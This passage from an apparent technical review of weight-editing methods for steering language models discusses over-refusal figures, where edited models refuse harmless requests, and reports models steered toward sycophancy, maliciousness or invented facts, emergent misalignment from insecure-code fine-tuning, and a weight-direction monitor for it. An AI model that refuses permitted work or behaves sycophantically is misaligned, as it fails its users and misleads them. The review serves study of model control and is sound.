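The paper's abstract reports toxicity reductions of up to 90.0% on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to lead to toxic continuations, and 49.2% on ToxiGen, which covers subtler hostility toward groups of people. (The scores in the table give 49.6% for ToxiGen.) The mean score fell by one point across the four ability tests, which cover mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and question answering in several languages. The whole procedure took half an hour on one GPU.

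Editing random rows achieved 79% of the improvement on RealToxicityPrompts but only 12% of the improvement on ToxiGen, so the evidence that the selection mattered is mixed. Wang and colleagues also trained all the model's weights to move its activations away from the toxic direction, which gave very similar scores of 19.3 and 74.8. It seems that almost any push along this direction reduces toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, while the ToxiGen result depends on where the push is applied. The ToxiGen difference could still come from the choice of layers rather than rows. When Wang and colleagues left the second quarter of the layers unedited, the ToxiGen score was 76.4, almost as high as the original model's.

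The method also reduced toxicity in other models. The ToxiGen score fell from 83.1 to 32.5 in Mistral-7B, but only from 84.2 to 67.7 in the larger LLaMA2-70B. With probes for other behaviours, LLaMA2-7B-Chat refused 77.4% of harmful requests, up from 64.6%, and LLaMA2-7B gave positive replies to 54.8% of negative messages, up from 36.4%. Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether the edits also led to more refusals of harmless requests.

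Some of the detoxified text makes little sense. One hostile prompt about Chinese people produced a sentence ending "we will be in china in 10 minutes". The perplexity test wouldn't detect this damage because it uses Wikipedia text, which is unlikely to activate the edited neurons.

### Deriving the Steer2Edit update

Model Surgery adds the same multiple of one vector to every selected row. Sun and colleagues instead derive the direction and size of each change from the weights of the component being edited. They first calculate a steering vector v toward the desired behaviour for each attention block and MLP block from that block's outputs.

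Let W be the weights of one component, either a head's output projection or a single MLP column, and let h be its input. Sun and colleagues add a rank-one update λukᵀ to W, which shifts the component's output by λu(k · h). They determine λ, u and k one at a time.

The edit must change the output only along v, which determines the output direction u. For any vector z perpendicular to v, the edit shifts the output along z by λ(z · u)(k · h). This shift is zero for every input only if z · u = 0. Since that must hold for every such z, u must point along v. The method sets u to v̂, which is v scaled to length 1.

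The choice of k starts from the component's existing output along v. This is v · Wh, which equals (Wᵀv) · h. Sun and colleagues want the edit to be strong on the inputs for which this number is large, so they choose the k that gives the highest possible correlation between k · h and (Wᵀv) · h. Setting k proportional to Wᵀv makes the correlation exactly 1. Scaled to length 1, the input direction is

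k̂ = Wᵀv / ‖Wᵀv‖

Substituting these two directions into the update gives a simpler description. For every input, the edit multiplies the component's output along v by

1 + λ / ‖Wᵀv̂‖

and leaves the rest of its output unchanged. Steer2Edit therefore turns up, turns down or reverses something the component already writes. For a single MLP neuron, as Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWEET*, point out, k̂ is just +1 or −1, so the edit simply adds a multiple of v̂ to the neuron's column.

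### How large each edit should be

The size of the edit depends on an importance score, the cosine similarity between v and the component's output on its average input μ:

g = cos(v, Wμ)

A positive score means that the component's average output points toward the behaviour, and a negative score means that it points away. Sun and colleagues choose all the sizes together by maximising

Σ gᵢλᵢ − ρ Σ (α|λᵢ| + ½(1 − α)λᵢ²)

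The first sum rewards edits that agree with the scores. The absolute values in the penalty push small edits to exactly zero, and the squares hold down large ones. A larger ρ makes all edits smaller, and α sets the balance between the two penalties. (This α is unrelated to the strength in Model Surgery.)

Each λ can be solved for separately. When λ is positive, the derivative is g − ρα − ρ(1 − α)λ, and setting it to zero gives λ = (g − ρα) / (ρ(1 − α)). This solution is positive only if g is greater than ρα. The negative case mirrors it, and scores between −ρα and ρα give no edit. The result is a *soft-threshold rule*:

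λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, the threshold ρα is 0.2 and the denominator is 0.3.

| Score g | Amount above the threshold | Edit size λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.3 = 1.0 |
| −0.35 | 0.15 | −0.15 / 0.3 = −0.5 |
| 0.1 | none | 0 |

Suppose these scores belong to three MLP neurons with columns of length 1 and positive average activations. Each column's component along v then equals its score. The edit raises the first neuron's component from 0.5 to 1.5. For the second neuron, λ and k̂ are both negative, so the edit adds 0.5 and moves its component from −0.35 to 0.15. The second neuron now promotes the behaviour it opposed, which goes beyond the suppression that Sun and colleagues attribute to negative edits. On the average input, every edit pushes the output toward v, whatever the sign of the neuron's score.

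### Safety, truthfulness and shorter reasoning

Sun and colleagues tested Steer2Edit on three behaviours, with two models for each. They compared it with three activation steering methods: RepEngineering, which adds a vector at every layer, and CAA and ODESteer, which intervene at one layer. They measured utility as average accuracy on benchmarks such as GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonsenseQA and CodeMMLU (programming).

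| Behaviour | Models | Measure | Gain over the strongest steering baseline at matched utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct | Refusal of harmful requests written to get past safeguards | 17.2% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-2-2B, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | Higher probability for a true answer than for a plausible false one | 9.8% |
| Reasoning length | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, OpenMath-Nemotron-7B | Tokens generated while reasoning | 12.2% |

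"Matched utility" compares edited models with steered ones, not with the original models. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's refusal rate on the harmful requests rose from 49.9% to 88.2%, but its utility fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. LLaMA-3-8B's truthfulness rose from 40.3% to 53.1%, while its utility fell from 65.8% to 62.7%. Qwen's reasoning on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, shrank from 6,675 tokens to about 4,100. Its accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 96.9% for a variant of the edit that barely shortened the reasoning.

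Steer2Edit also had more room for tuning than the steering baselines. Sun and colleagues searched over α and separate values of ρ for heads and neurons, starting with 125 combinations and then trying a finer grid for each model and behaviour. For the baselines, they varied the steering strength. They chose the settings on held-out data, so Steer2Edit wasn't tuned on the test questions, but some of its gain may still come from the wider search.

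In the safety experiments, the steering vector v contrasted refusals of harmful requests with helpful answers to harmless ones. The two sets differ in subject matter as well as refusal, so v may partly represent dangerous topics.

The truthfulness measure compares only the probabilities a model assigns to two given answers, so a broken model can score well on it. When Sun and colleagues removed the sparsity penalty, LLaMA-3-8B scored 0% on all three utility tests but 57.95% on truthfulness, higher than the working edited model's 53.1%. The full method still produced an improvement when the training examples were labelled by Claude Opus 4.6 instead of QwQ-32B, with 50.6% on truthfulness and 66.3% on utility.

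### Larger models, over-refusal and AlphaEdit

Steer2Edit reduced utility much more in LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. It raised refusals from 66.6% to 97.0%, but utility fell from 51.8% to 35.7%, and accuracy in school mathematics fell from 48.3% to 26.9%. The safest steered version had a refusal rate of 79.4% and a utility of 37.9%. A developer who cared about utility might prefer a weaker steering setting, which had a refusal rate of 78.9% and a utility of 48.1%. The trade-off was far better in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also accepts images. Steer2Edit raised that model's refusals from 73.9% to 98.2% and lowered its utility by only 0.6 points.

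Sun and colleagues tested for over-refusal with about 1,000 harmless requests from OR-Bench that cautious models often refuse. The original LLaMA-2-7B-Chat already refused 60.1% of them, and the model edited with Steer2Edit refused 66.4%. With steering at a similar over-refusal rate (65.8%), the model refused only 60.5% of harmful requests, compared with 88.1% with Steer2Edit. So a general increase in refusals doesn't explain most of the safety gain.

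AlphaEdit, a method for changing individual facts, restricts its edits to directions that leave a chosen set of other inputs undisturbed. Sun and colleagues adapted it to safety and truthfulness, where it had almost no effect. The refusal rate rose from 49.9% to 50.3%, and truthfulness fell from 40.3% to 39.9%. They conclude that the restriction is too tight for controlling behaviour. But AlphaEdit also changed only one layer's MLP, while Steer2Edit could change heads and neurons throughout the model, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

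Fu and colleagues tried Steer2Edit on a different problem, making five reasoning models less easily distracted by irrelevant details in mathematics questions. Steer2Edit was their strongest baseline on the two models they report in most detail. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised accuracy from 46.1% to 56.4% on questions with distractions and from 60.0% to 65.4% on the original questions. Their own method, which removes a component's output along an unwanted direction, reached 61.5% and 63.3%, respectively.

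Steer2Edit can be sensitive to its settings. Before any edit, the five models averaged 77.3% accuracy on the tuning questions. With α = 0.1 and edits to both heads and neurons, average accuracy was 83.7% at ρ = 0.5 but 60.8% at ρ = 0.3.

### Do the edits reveal which components govern a behaviour?

Sun and colleagues write that the edits "reveal which components mediate each target behavior", which they infer from the edits' sizes. The best edits for safety and truthfulness were mostly confined to a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning were spread over many MLP neurons.

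The importance score measures how closely a component's average output aligns with a direction. It is calculated without intervening on the component, so it doesn't show whether the component causes refusal. A head could score highly just because its output reflects a refusal already determined in earlier layers. Fu and colleagues compare this kind of projection to direct logit attribution, which measures a component's direct contribution to a token's score. Neither measures the component's indirect effects through later layers.

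The score also doesn't depend on the size of a component's average output. Suppose v̂ = (1, 0) and two components have average outputs of (0.01, 0) and (3, 4). The first scores 1 and the second scores 0.6, although the second contributes 300 times as much along v.

Whether the map looks sparse or dense depends partly on the settings. In the final search for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, α ranged from 0.70 to 0.90, ρ for heads from 0.16 to 0.24 and ρ for neurons from 0.35 to 0.55. At the middle of these ranges, only heads scoring above 0.16 and neurons scoring above 0.36 were edited. For the reasoning models, α was between 0.05 and 0.20, which lowers the threshold and spreads the edits over more components. These settings performed best, so the contrast is evidence about which edits work, not an independent measurement of where the behaviours are located.

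Sun and colleagues obtained better evidence by editing only heads or only neurons. Editing heads alone produced most of the gain in refusals, while editing neurons alone produced most of the reduction in reasoning length. This suggests that editing the two kinds of component has different effects, but it doesn't identify the individual heads or neurons responsible.

The ablations tested parts of the formula. Each score below is an average over six models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column multiplies the average behaviour score by the average utility.

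| Version | Behaviour | Utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.786 | 0.544 | 0.427 |
| Average input μ used as k | 0.761 | 0.406 | 0.309 |
| Strongest input direction of W used as k | 0.589 | 0.592 | 0.349 |
| Score not divided by the size of the output | 0.413 | 0.094 | 0.039 |
| Same number of components, chosen with a hard cut-off | 0.606 | 0.447 | 0.271 |
| No sparsity penalty (α = 0) | 0.350 | 0.217 | 0.076 |

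These results show that not every rank-one change along v works as well. Using the average input as k kept nearly all of the effect on behaviour but reduced utility much more, so the choice of input direction mainly protects the model's other abilities. The hard cut-off should select the same highest-scoring components as the soft threshold. If so, its worse result must come from the sizes of the edits, and the choice of components explains only part of the method's success.

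The two worst versions are harder to interpret. Without division by the size of the output, scores can go far beyond 1, so the same ρ and α produce much larger edits. The collapse could be due to these larger edits or to a worse ranking. Removing the sparsity penalty also enlarges the edits, and it spreads them. In the worked example, the sizes would go from 1.0, −0.5 and 0 to 1.0, −0.7 and 0.2.

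None of the ablations in *Steer2Edit* applied the same edit to other heads or neurons, so they don't show that editing a comparable subset would have less effect. Such a control is practical, since *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats its edits on random neurons from the same layers, with the same number of changes. Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with steering methods that select individual heads or activations, but they acknowledge that those methods chose their own components, so the comparison doesn't isolate the form of the edit.

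A strong edit may not require selecting individual components. In the later paper *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) also add a rank-one matrix whose output points along a steering vector, but they add it to the whole attention output projection in a band of layers, without scoring the heads. Its input direction combines all the original matrix's input directions, weighted by their strength and with signs chosen so that the average input pushes the output toward the behaviour. The added matrix had only 3% to 5% of the original's overall size.

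Perin and colleagues compared the two methods by making Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B more malicious, more prone to invent facts or more sycophantic. Their edit had a stronger effect than Steer2Edit in all six cases. In Llama, for example, it raised the sycophancy score from 3.6 to 94.6 out of 100, while Steer2Edit raised it to 81.4. Their edits kept Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, within 0.2 points of the original 68.3%, while Steer2Edit lowered it by 4.3 to 4.9 points. When they reversed the edits to suppress the same traits, each method had the stronger effect in three cases. However, Steer2Edit's edit against invented facts in Qwen reduced MMLU accuracy from 71.8% to 24.1%, about the level of guessing. The methods also differ in their input directions and edit sizes, so these results don't isolate the effect of selecting heads.

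## Does confining a fine-tuned edit to a few parameters help?

Fine-tuning can supply a *weight-space direction*, a difference between two sets of weights that can be scaled and added to a model. Adding it normally changes every matrix that the training updated. A mask can confine the change to a few parameters, but testing whether this improves the edit requires comparing the masked direction with the same direction unmasked and with a direction confined to other parameters.

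### Task arithmetic

The basic operation comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They fine-tuned a model on a task and subtracted the original weights θ₀ from the new weights θ₁. They called the result a task vector, τ, and added multiples of it to the original model:

τ = θ₁ − θ₀

θ′ = θ₀ + λτ

Setting λ to 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model, smaller positive values give a weaker version of it, and negative values move the model away from the task. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ using held-out data.

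To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, researchers first fine-tuned it on highly toxic online comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. They then subtracted a multiple of the resulting change in weights, called the task vector, from the original model.

| GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
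| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to make toxic comments less likely | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |

The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change matters, not just its size. But both vectors covered the whole model, so the comparison isn't evidence about any particular subset of parameters.

Task vectors can also be added. With eight image classification tasks, a model that combined two task vectors kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models, and a model that combined all eight kept 91.2%. Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks were nearly perpendicular, which may be why they interfered little with each other.

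Subtraction worked less well on a larger language model. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025), subtracting a toxic task vector from LLaMA-2-7B did not reduce toxicity much without also harming reasoning and general knowledge. The paper attributes this to a component that the toxic vector shares with vectors for unrelated tasks. Its method isolates the toxic part by comparing the vector with seven others from models fine-tuned on material such as physics books and general instructions.

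### Contrastive weight steering

Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, use a second fine-tuned copy of the model to cancel whatever the training has in common. For sycophancy, they asked a model simple questions under a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's text) that called for sycophantic answers, and then under one that called for the opposite. They removed the system prompts and fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set of answers, using LoRA. If θ₊ and θ₋ are the weights of the two copies, the steering direction w and the edited model θ′ are

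w = θ₊ − θ₋

θ′ = θ₀ + αw

Suppose that training on either set of answers shifts the weights θ₀ by s, because both sets have the same question format and writing style. The behaviour adds b in one copy and −b in the other. Then θ₊ = θ₀ + s + b and θ₋ = θ₀ + s − b, so w = θ₊ − θ₋ = 2b. The shared shift s cancels exactly only if the effects of training are additive. Fierro and Roger suggest that scaling w works because fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the model responds almost linearly.

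Earlier studies had tested activation steering against sycophancy on questions fairly close to the examples that defined the steering vector. On questions further from those examples, persona vectors, a form of activation steering, were surprisingly weak, and weight steering did better. The difference was larger in what the answers claimed than in their tone. This matters because a model can sound less deferential while still agreeing with a user's mistake.

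Fierro and Roger also tried to undo sycophancy that fine-tuning had introduced. They trained a model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user proposes an answer. The user's answer was always correct in training and always wrong in the test, so a model that had learned to agree would fail. Weight steering again worked better than activation steering. It only partly reduced the sycophancy but kept the improvement on the task.

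In another experiment, the model learned never to refuse by training on school mathematics problems, and then received harmful requests phrased like those problems. Steering its weights with a direction calculated from a narrow set of flagrantly harmful requests restored refusals, but steering its activations with the same data did not. Refusals also generalised surprisingly far when examples of them were mixed into the mathematics training, so a developer who can still change the training data may not need either kind of steering.

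Activation steering toward "evil" behaviour carried over less well to multiple-choice questions about ethical and unethical actions. When the model reasoned before answering, the results depended heavily on the prompt's format. Activation steering also produced more final answers that contradicted the model's reasoning.

The two kinds of steering can behave differently for a mathematical reason. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out that fine-tuning an MLP block changes the output F(x) that the block adds to the residual stream but leaves its input x alone. Steering applied after the block can act only on the sum x + F(x). Each method can therefore make changes that the other can't, and the paper found that training both together could outperform either one. This difference makes the results plausible, but it doesn't explain why weight steering in particular generalised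 better on sycophancy.

The evidence for weight steering's advantage is still limited. Fierro and Roger compared it with few forms of activation steering and checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests. A reader of their online summary tried the method on a different problem, making authority matter less in a model's moral judgements. Weight steering scored 19.0 on the reader's main measure, slightly above a carefully written prompt at 17.4, but eight activation-based methods scored higher. The reader used a weaker setting for weight steering than for the other methods, so a fair comparison might change the ranking.

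The same directions may help developers monitor training. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in many other situations, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Fierro and Roger calculated the cosine similarity between the weight change from a fine-tuning run and an "evil" weight direction. With a few exceptions, this similarity distinguished runs on datasets that cause emergent misalignment from control runs.

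This test doesn't require finding a prompt on which the model misbehaves, so it might reveal rare problems that ordinary evaluations miss. But it produces a single number of uncertain reliability, and Fierro and Roger doubt that a developer could do much with it. The test may also detect only the kinds of misalignment that people already recognise, since the direction is calculated from those.

### Restricting the direction to a circuit

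Contrastive weight steering doesn't select a parameter subset. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, add that step. Their method, C-ΔΘ, is meant to make a model refuse a chosen category of requests without refusing harmless ones. It has four steps:

1. They take a harmful prompt and append either a refusal opening, such as "I must politely decline", or a compliant one, such as "Sure! Allow me to". EAP-IG then estimates how much each MLP output channel contributes to the difference in what the model predicts next.
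2. They average the absolute scores over many prompts and put the highest-scoring 15% or 20% of channels in the mask. These channels contain less than 5% of the model's weights.
3. They fine-tune two copies of the model on the harmful prompts, one with refusal openings and one with compliant openings. Before each update, they set the gradient to zero for every weight outside the mask.
4. They subtract the second copy's weights from the first's and add a multiple α of the difference to the original model.

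Step 3 is called gradient masking. If three weights have gradients of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5 and the mask is (1, 0, 1), the training uses 0.3, 0 and 0.5. The second weight keeps its original value in both copies, so the difference between the copies is zero for that weight and the final edit can't change it.

Kasliwal and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 3 and chose the one that gave the most refusals of harmful prompts while keeping over-refusal below 10%, or below 15% for health and legal prompts.

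The scores in step 1 measure how channels respond to the beginning of a refusal, not how the model decides that a request is harmful, because both runs use the same harmful prompt and the opening words are supplied. This is narrower than the paper's term "refusal-causal" suggests. Masks for different categories had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.571, compared with about 0.11 for random masks of the same size. Kasliwal and colleagues infer that refusal depends on a shared subnetwork, but using the same openings for every category could also produce much of this overlap.

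The meaning of "channel" is also unclear. The paper describes a channel as a column of the second MLP matrix, which would be one neuron's value vector. But it reports 4,096 channels per block in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 14,336 neurons per block and a residual stream of width 4,096. That count matches the matrix's rows, so the edit may change output coordinates instead of individual neurons.

The experiments covered six models, three Llama and three Gemma, and five categories of prompts: crime, hate, health, legal and sexual. Each category had 700 training prompts and 500 test prompts. Kasliwal and colleagues trained each edit with only one random seed and measured over-refusal on 500 general harmless instructions. The label "harmful" is loose, since one health example asks for "three words on feeling unwell today", which a developer would want refused only under a strict policy against medical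 advice.

Across the 30 combinations of model and category, the edited models refused 14.2% to 92.8% of harmful prompts and 0.6% to 15.8% of harmless ones. The original models refused at most 1.4% of the harmless prompts. Llama-3.1-8B's general knowledge and mathematics scores changed little, but its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell by up to 8.5 points. The edits also raised its refusal rate on disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, from 32.0% to between 53.4% and 92.4%, depending on the category used for the edit.

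The edits were less selective between categories. In Gemma-3-4B, the crime edit raised refusals on a small set of legal and tax-evasion requests from 30% to 95%, while the legal edit raised them to only 75%.

Kasliwal and colleagues also combined edits for several categories. Where both masks include a channel, their rule averages the two changes, and where only one does, it halves that change. This is the same as averaging the two edits everywhere, which is ordinary task-vector addition at half strength. Gemma-3-4B refused 88.2% of target prompts with the sexual-content edit alone and 53.0% with the health edit alone, with about 6% over-refusal in each case. With the edits combined, it refused 82.2% and 39.6%, with 1.6% over-refusal. Kasliwal and colleagues interpret the drop in over-refusal as better selectivity, but halving the strength of each edit could also explain it.

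### The same edit without the mask

To test the mask, Kasliwal and colleagues applied contrastive weight steering without it, to all the MLP output matrices. On crime prompts, Llama-3.1-8B with the masked edit refused 83.6% of harmful prompts and 2.6% of harmless ones (13 of 500), compared with 86.0% and 15.4% (77 of 500) with the unmasked edit. They attribute the difference to the mask.

However, the two edits were also trained differently. The unmasked version used LoRA for 25 epochs (passes through the data) on about 4,000 examples, while the masked version trained the selected weights directly for 8 epochs on a category's 700 prompts. By these figures, the unmasked copies received well over ten times as many updates. The extra training could have made the unmasked edit less selective, regardless of which parameters it changed.

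Kasliwal and colleagues also used different rules to choose the two edits' strengths. They limited over-refusal when choosing α for the masked edit, but chose the unmasked edit's strength to match the masked edit's rate of harmful refusals. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025), which also confines task vectors to selected parameters, uses a fairer rule in its subtraction tests. It requires every method to keep at least 95% of the model's performance on a control task, and compares how far each lowers accuracy on the target task.

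The crime result also isn't typical of all 30 combinations. The masked edit was better on both measures in at least eight. In three (hate and health prompts in Llama-3.2-3B, and hate prompts in Llama-3.2-1B), the unmasked edit refused more harmful prompts without refusing more harmless ones. Most of the others involved a trade-off. The paper is therefore wrong to conclude that C-ΔΘ "Pareto-dominates" unmasked steering, meaning that it is at least as good on both measures.

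| Model and prompts | Masked: harmful refused | Masked: harmless refused | Unmasked: harmful refused | Unmasked: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, crime | 83.6% | 2.6% | 86.0% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B, crime | 88.8% | 3.0% | 71.4% | 3.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B, sexual | 84.0% | 1.2% | 65.8% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sexual | 63.8% | 7.2% | 63.6% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, hate | 71.8% | 3.6% | 74.0% | 0.8% |
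| Llama-3.2-3B, health | 24.2% | 8.4% | 32.8% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, hate | 75.4% | 3.4% | 76.8% | 3.4% |

On sexual prompts, Llama-3.1-8B refused almost the same share of harmful prompts with either edit, but the unmasked edit caused about half as much over-refusal as the masked one. This is the reverse of the pattern on crime prompts in the same model.

With 500 prompts per test, differences of two or three points could easily be chance, and a single seed doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs. Two results in the paper suggest they may vary a lot. In the main comparison, Llama-3.2-3B with the masked crime edit refused 67.0% of harmful prompts and 10.8% of harmless ones. In the experiment on combining categories, the same model with the crime edit refused 81.2% and 1.4%. Changing the strength would normally move both rates in the same direction, so something else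 must have differed. The reported strengths are also inconsistent. For crime prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, α is 3.0 in one table and 0.7 in another.

Kasliwal and colleagues also tested a less restricted edit on Gemma-3-4B, using LoRA to change every linear layer. They report this edit mainly at a strength of 1.5, where it refused 99.0% of sexual prompts but also 32.2% of harmless ones. At a strength of 1.0, it refused 83.0% of sexual prompts and 3.6% of harmless ones, compared with 74.2% and 3.2% for the masked edit. The masked edit did better on crime prompts, refusing 90.8% of them and 2.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 83.6% and 2.2% for the unrestricted edit. They argue that the unrestricted edit is hard to tune because over-refusal jumps between strengths of 1.0 and 1.5, but they tested no strengths in between.

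They also tested a model fine-tuned only to refuse, without subtracting a compliant copy. It refused between 18.6% and 99.2% of harmless prompts. They say the strength of this approach can't be adjusted. However, task arithmetic lets an editor add only a fraction of the fine-tuning change to the original model. The result therefore shows that refusal training is a bad edit at full strength, but not how much of the improvement comes from subtracting the compliant copy.

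Activation steering did badly on crime prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, where the model refused 84.6% of harmful prompts but also 25.0% of harmless ones. With a conditional version, which adds the steering vector only when a check detects harmful content in the prompt, the model refused 81.8% of harmful prompts and 1.8% of harmless ones. This is about as good as the masked edit, but the conditional version was much less reliable in other models. For example, Llama-3.2-1B refused 48.6% of harmless prompts with it.

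### Editing the lowest-ranked channels

A second test changes only the mask. Kasliwal and colleagues trained edits on the channels with the lowest EAP-IG scores, using the same number of channels, data and strength as for the real mask. The table gives the share of harmful prompts refused, with over-refusal in brackets.

| Model and prompts | Original | Lowest-ranked channels | Real mask |
|---|---|---|---|
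| Llama-3.1-8B, crime | 42.2% (1.2%) | 65.0% (1.2%) | 83.6% (2.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hate | 61.8% (1.4%) | 74.6% (1.0%) | 83.6% (1.0%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, health | 12.2% (1.2%) | 19.0% (0.8%) | 51.4% (10.8%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 4.4% (1.2%) | 18.8% (1.6%) | 42.6% (6.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sexual | 8.4% (1.2%) | 46.2% (1.8%) | 63.8% (7.2%) |
| Gemma-3-4B, crime | 34.8% (0.4%) | 79.8% (2.8%) | 90.8% (2.8%) |
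| Gemma-3-4B, hate | 64.6% (0.4%) | 87.0% (0.6%) | 91.0% (1.2%) |
| Gemma-3-4B, health | 4.6% (0.4%) | 62.6% (26.4%) | 52.2% (9.6%) |
| Gemma-3-4B, legal | 1.0% (0.4%) | 27.2% (8.2%) | 36.8% (11.2%) |
| Gemma-3-4B, sexual | 8.0% (0.4%) | 70.6% (3.2%) | 74.2% (3.2%) |

On average, editing the lowest-ranked channels in Llama-3.1-8B increased refusals about half as much as the real mask did, a shortfall of about 20 points. In Gemma-3-4B, it produced 92% of the real mask's increase, a shortfall of about 4 points. Without the health result, the Gemma figures are 85% and 7 points.

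Kasliwal and colleagues discuss the size of the gap only for Llama and conclude that EAP-IG selects "causally relevant components, not an arbitrary parameter subset". They add that the inverse mask, which edits the lowest-ranked channels, reached substantial refusal rates only on crime and hate, where the original models already refused many prompts. Their figures contradict this, since the inverse mask raised refusals on sexual prompts from 8.4% to 46.2% in Llama and from 8.0% to 70.6% in Gemma.

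The Llama results do suggest that the ranking has some value for choosing where to edit, but the 20-point gap may overstate that value. Kasliwal and colleagues chose each strength to suit the real mask and didn't adjust it for the inverse one. With the inverse edits, Llama refused only 0.8% to 1.8% of harmless prompts, far below the limits of 10% and 15%, so there was room to make those edits stronger. A fair comparison would test both masks at a range of strengths and measure how many harmful prompts the model refuses with each at the same level of over-refusal.

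On the crime and sexual prompts, Gemma's over-refusal happened to be the same with the real mask as with the inverse edit. With the real mask, Gemma refused 11 percentage points more of the crime prompts and 3.6 points more of the sexual prompts. On health prompts, the real mask's advantage was selectivity, because the inverse edit made Gemma refuse more harmful prompts but also 26.4% of harmless ones. A weaker inverse edit would probably have reduced both kinds of refusal, and might have come close to the real mask.

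The inverse edits can succeed even if EAP-IG ranks the channels correctly, because its scores estimate what each channel does in the original model, and fine-tuning can give a channel a new role. For the same reason, the success of the real mask doesn't confirm that its channels caused refusals before the edit. Editing those channels is enough to increase refusals, but in Gemma most of the increase is possible without editing them.

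Where the real mask does better, the layers it covers may be responsible. In Llama-3.1-8B, the highest-ranked channels were concentrated in layers 1 to 6 and the final layer, so the lowest-ranked ones probably came mostly from other layers. Kasliwal and colleagues didn't test a random mask, or one that took the same number of channels from each layer as the real mask. The Llama gap could therefore reflect a difference between early and middle layers that has little to do with the individual channels.

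## Can parameter edits make a model less biased?

An edit meant to reduce social bias usually has to make two answers equally likely, such as "he" and "she" after the name of a profession. This is harder to evaluate than an edit that pushes a model toward one kind of answer, such as refusals, because damaging a model can also even out its probabilities.

### How benchmarks measure bias

StereoSet contains sentences with a gap, such as "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", and three words to fill each gap. One is stereotypical ("soft"), one is anti-stereotypical ("determined") and one is meaningless ("fish"). The *stereotype score*, ideally 50%, is the percentage of sentences for which the model gives the stereotypical word a higher probability than the anti-stereotypical one. The *language modelling score* is the percentage of comparisons in which the model gives a meaningful word a higher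 probability than the meaningless one.

Suppose a model assigns the three probabilities at random. The stereotypical word then beats the anti-stereotypical one half the time, which gives the model the ideal stereotype score of 50%. Only the language modelling score, also 50%, reveals that the model is useless. StereoSet combines the two in a score called ICAT:

ICAT = language score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

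| Model | Stereotype score | Language score | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Always stereotypical | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Random | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| LLaMA 7B | 71.9 | 95.5 | 53.7 |

The LLaMA figures come from *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2023). LLaMA is a working language model, yet its combined score is barely better than random choice, so a study needs to report both parts of the score. The stereotype score also ignores how strong each preference is, so a model that strongly favours the stereotype in half the sentences and strongly opposes it in the other half still scores 50%.

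CrowS-Pairs consists of sentence pairs written by crowd workers and covers nine types of bias. In one pair, the first sentence states that women don't know how to drive and the second that men do. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotyped sentence the higher probability, and again 50% is ideal. Because there is no meaningless option, the score can't distinguish an unbiased model from one that chooses at random. *GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) leaves CrowS-Pairs out of its tests because Blodgett and colleagues had found spurious correlations and flawed assumptions about social categories in it. Such a correlation can arise in the driving example because the two sentences differ in a negation as well as in gender.

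WinoBias tests whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse notified the patient that his shift would be ending in an hour", "his" refers to the nurse, which goes against the stereotype that nurses are women. The bias measure is the model's accuracy on sentences that fit stereotypes minus its accuracy on sentences that don't. This difference is zero if the model guesses randomly, and it shrinks if the model gets worse only on the stereotypical sentences.

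BBQ uses multiple-choice questions about short stories. In the ambiguous version, the story doesn't contain the answer, so the model should choose an option such as "not enough information". In the disambiguated version, the story contains the answer. The bias score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the model's answers don't lean toward the stereotype. A model that answers at random also scores about 0, and a model that always chooses "not enough information" gets every ambiguous question right.

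Limisiewicz and colleagues cite studies in which measures of gender bias correlated only weakly with each other. An improvement on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of improvement on another, or in the free text a model writes for users.

### Which components carry gender information?

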